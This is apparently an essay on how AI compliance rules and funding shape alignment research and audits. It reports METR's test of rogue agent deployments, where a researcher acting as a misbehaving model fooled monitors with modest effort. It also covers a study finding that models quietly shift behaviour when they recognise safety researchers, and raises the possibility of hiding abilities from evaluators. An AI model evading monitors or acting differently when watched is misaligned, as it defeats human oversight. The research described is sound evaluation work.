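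A duty to assess a risk does not necessarily lead to research, even when the science is immature. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess it. In its framework, the company argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release. That may well be right, since a propaganda campaign involves many accounts and a laboratory test usually involves one conversation. But this approach also lets the company meet its duty largely with a monitoring team rather than new research.

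Developers also write these frameworks themselves and can weaken them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approached dangerous limits. Even after a year of the EU's code, the index's reviewers gave no company better than C- for existential safety, the lowest-scoring area across the industry. These grades are the opinions of a panel chosen by a campaigning organisation, published a month before the AI Office could enforce its rules.

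### One duty, from the law to a new method

Loss of control is the best place to look for an effect, because the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assess it and there is no settled way to do so. Even the term was vague when the Code appeared. Four months later, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a paper from Apollo Research, reviewed the literature and proposed three degrees of loss of control, based on how many people an event harms, how badly it harms them, and how hard the harm is to interrupt.

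OpenAI's framework implements the duty through three tiers. A model in the lowest tier deceives people only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to. One in the middle tier can reliably avoid detection by several methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. In the highest tier, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI says these tiers, apart from the parts about self-improvement, are also exploratory and may change substantially. More research could help OpenAI settle them, but the framework does not commit the company to any. The tiers also mainly describe a model's capabilities, so a developer could place a model in one without learning much about its goals.

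The model reports that developers send to the AI Office are confidential. One of the closest public equivalents is Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 assessment of whether the model might take harmful actions that nobody intended. METR reviewed an unredacted copy and then a revised version, received on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve the report in places.

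*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first report of this kind, describes itself as practice for possible future obligations under the company's own safety policy. METR reviewed that one too. EU law did not give rise to these reports, but it may make them harder to abandon.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. It examined whether the agents could start and sustain a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. The usual practice is to test one model when it goes on sale, which reveals little about an agent that was working inside the company before then.

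METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how it reached an answer:

- To measure what agents could do, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems.
- To judge what they might try, it collected real incidents and rated each for deceptiveness and for how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment.
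- To test the safeguards, one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model.

The researcher managed to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

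| Step | What happened | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Company rules | OpenAI wrote loss-of-control tiers for the EU and California | OpenAI |
| Model report | Anthropic assessed the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| Outside review | METR checked Anthropic's report | Mainly METR's donors |
| New method | METR assessed agents at four companies | Mainly METR's donors, with access from the companies |

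The only compliance money that clearly reached METR was its small AI Office contract. New rules give developers and governments more reasons to ask for METR's help, but METR won't take fees from developers, so its income doesn't rise with the requests. This independence is very valuable, and donors are covering most of its cost.

Donated money had also made METR a better reviewer. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's survey about the use of its models, drawing on earlier work that showed how hard it is to get reliable answers to such questions. METR's *Why donate?* describes one of its trials, in which experienced programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

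### What deeper audits would need

Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and frontier developers to pay for research that would make the top two AI Assurance Levels feasible. They ask insurers to help fund checks on the quality of existing audits, but not this research. This suggests they don't expect ordinary buyers of assurance to pay for the underlying science.

Only part of this would be alignment research. Proving that a company has no hidden computers is a security problem. AVERI's BenchRisk, which rates the quality of benchmarks, could help an auditor vouch for a company's private tests without revealing them, but it would not show what goals a model has. The alignment part is finding out whether a model behaves the same way when it is not being audited.

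In August 2026, *User awareness in frontier models*, a Transluce study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, showed how difficult this is. The study was based on an ordinary feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which tells the model a logged-in user's email address. The researchers gave Claude the same tasks under 280 identities. Seventy were well-known people in AI, and another 70 had invented names but the same employers. The rest were celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans.

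Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers and handle requests that might be harmful. The user's identity was irrelevant to all four tasks. When the user was a well-known AI figure, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problems. It also graded answers slightly more harshly and more often reasoned before answering.

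Those averages are small, but some individuals had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The five identities that changed Claude's behaviour most were all safety researchers, who made up only 23 of the 280 identities.

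The pattern extended beyond Claude. Zhong and colleagues compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families, and 22 reported lower confidence when they thought they were talking to her. The drop was statistically significant in 16. In a full test of another developer's model, GLM-5.2, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect and Askell came 45th. An auditor therefore can't just draw up a list of names that models react to.

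Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming less useful as a check. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, and GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases. In the newest Claude and GPT models the figure was below 3%, though their behaviour still changed. (Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, was an exception.)

Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in these changes, but they worry that a model might one day hide its abilities from evaluators, or manipulate powerful people, because it recognised them. Many alignment evaluations use made-up people and companies, so they would miss behaviour that depends on a real identity.

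More money for the same evaluations would not help. If a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations with invented users and 3% of those with real employees, running ten times as many tests with invented users would estimate the 1% more precisely but would not reveal the 3%. Hiding the auditor's name is not enough either, because models can recognise some people from their writing style. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce: "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

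Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that reading a random sample of conversations won't reveal new problems before they happen. Apollo wants evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings, which might show that it has detected a test even if its output never mentions one. Auditors couldn't rely on any of these approaches without more research, but a buyer who accepts tests with invented users has no reason to pay for that research.

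### Fees that subsidise research

Evaluators can also use the profit from routine work to pay for research. According to *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI, a non-profit that does alignment research, has a formal policy of charging commercial developers market rates where practical and putting the revenue towards its charitable mission. It limits income from these developers to 10% of its total revenue to protect its independence.

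The limit also keeps the subsidy small. If an organisation with $20 million in revenue earned the full 10% ($2 million) from developers, and the work cost $1.5 million, it would have $500,000 left for research, enough to pay a few researchers.

Apollo has no such cap and hopes to earn much more. Its product, Watcher, monitors AI agents for companies that use them, and processes trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) each month. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes how its researchers work on ways to catch misbehaving agents, its product team sells these methods, and customers' experience shows where they fail. Apollo publishes its findings so that developers can improve their own monitors.

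Customers may pull the research towards their own problems. A bank may care a lot about an agent that leaks passwords and very little about one that might scheme in three years. Apollo has tried to guard against this by reserving a seat on its three-person board for a director who is allowed to put its mission ahead of other considerations. But the other two directors can outvote that one, and investors will eventually want a return. Still, a company that sells monitoring sees how agents behave in real use, which a grant-funded laboratory may find hard to arrange.

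### Reasons to expect little, or even harm

Standards can lock in today's evaluation methods. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* reports that the AI Office's €9.08 million tender pays for evaluation tools, a reference procedure and a reporting template. Once developers know which procedure the AI Office prefers, they take a risk by trying another. The EU code's state-of-the-art requirement reduces this problem, but someone must first pay to develop a better test.

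Sceptics can also point out that leading developers did much of this work before the law required it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., July 2025) matched the Code's measures to things companies were already doing.

This is true of the tests but less so of the terms on which they are done. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reported that OpenAI had the final say over which parts of an evaluator's report went into its published account of a model. Developers can also stop voluntary work whenever it becomes inconvenient, as the weakened pledges show. A legal duty might do more to protect existing research teams in bad years than to create new ones.

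The shortage of staff is a more serious objection, at least for the next few years. *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) reproduces a statement by METR's founder, Beth Barnes, that her organisation and others like it felt "woefully under-resourced". She said they were struggling to carry out all the assessments that companies and governments wanted while also developing the science to assess more capable models. The same people do both, so a team of twelve that spends two months a year on assessments loses the equivalent of two full-time researchers.

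Some of that time goes on paperwork. METR (2025) wrote a free template for the safety framework that the EU's code requires, with sections on topics such as risk tiers and who is responsible for what. The template probably saved many other people work, and it may have led some developers to promise more than they otherwise would have. Writing it was still an unusual use of time for an organisation that measures dangerous capabilities.

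More money would attract more people, though training them takes time. METR reported in June that donations had allowed it to hire researchers from leading doctoral programmes. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand. New audit firms will therefore try to recruit people who now do alignment research, and may well offer them higher salaries than non-profits can.

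Finally, companies can relabel ordinary work as safety. A filter that stops an agent from leaking passwords is useful, but a security team would probably have built it anyway. OpenAI's framework includes its security certificates, which customers already asked for. A fair test of such claims is whether the work could show that a model has goals its developer did not intend, or make such goals rarer. Password filters and security certificates do neither.

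### What the money automates

Compliance spending also affects which tasks AI takes over. Commercial compliance tools tend to automate paperwork. For example, Delve's agents fill in security questionnaires, and the governance platforms that Gartner tracks gather evidence for auditors.

Transluce's software Docent searches records of AI agents' behaviour for patterns. Zhong and colleagues used it to check 14,066 trials for signs that Claude had mentioned the user's identity or suspected a test. It flagged identity in 118 trials and a suspected test in 213. Reading all 14,066 at five minutes each would have taken one person working full-time about 29 weeks.

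Transluce also trains "investigator" agents to look for rare but realistic bad behaviour in other models. For example, they found a tendency to recommend self-harm to users in an open-weight model, which anybody can download. More than 25 organisations have used Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and Apollo. Transluce says it builds its tools with philanthropic money so that it can design them openly and in the public interest.

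Gartner expects companies to spend $492 million on governance platforms in 2026, about 45 times Transluce's fundraising target. The ratio exaggerates the difference because it compares a worldwide market with a single non-profit. But buyers do have more reason to pay for tools that produce evidence than for tools that might find problems.

Faster paperwork could help research by giving experts their time back, but it could equally make things worse by giving reviewers more to read. Barnes complained that METR already struggles to read and respond to all the safety claims that developers make. If AI lets a developer write a 300-page report in an afternoon, someone still has to check whether the argument holds. Tools like Docent could help with that, but only if donors or regulators fund their development as quickly as companies buy writing tools.

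### How the sums compare

Public contracts for this work are small. The loss-of-control part of the AI Office's tender is worth about €1.8 million. FAR.AI leads the group that won the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where it will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. In Britain, Contracts Finder (2025) lists a £2.3 million contract to run an outside-evaluations fund for what is now the AI Security Institute. The contract lasted just over five months and mainly concerned dangerous capabilities.

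| Money | Amount | Main use | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office tender | €9.08 million | Evaluation tools, templates and monitoring | 4 and 5, perhaps some 6 |
| UK evaluation fund, 2024–25 | £2.3 million | Tests of dangerous capabilities | 4 |
| AVERI's fundraising | $7.5 million | Research on audits | Supports 4 and 5 |
| Transluce's target for one year | $11 million | Tools for studying models | 5 and 6 |
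| Coefficient Giving's 2025 gifts to MATS | $15.5 million | Training alignment researchers | 6 |
| Anthropic and Accenture's plan | At least $2 billion over five years | Embedded evaluation | Mostly 4 and 5 |

MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists the gifts to MATS, a research training programme. In one year, one philanthropist gave this programme more than the value of the AI Office's entire tender. The plan by Anthropic and Accenture averages at least $400 million a year, much more than everything else in the table combined, but it is voluntary, so it is not yet compliance demand. If the two companies spent 5% of that on new methods, research would gain at least $20 million a year, more than MATS received from Coefficient Giving in 2025.

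Developers publish too little about their alignment budgets for a direct comparison, but the FRONTIER Act's upper tier gives a sense of scale. It starts at $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. For a company at that threshold, a yearly audit at the illustrative price of $2 million would cost 0.06% of annual development spending. Devoting 1% to alignment research would come to $33 million a year, roughly three times the value of the AI Office's tender.

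A rule that changed developers' own budgets could therefore do far more for alignment research than one that only created fees for outsiders. If five companies of this size each moved another 1% of their development spending into alignment research, they would add about $167 million a year. The AI Act, SB 53 and the Illinois law do not require developers to spend a set share on alignment research.
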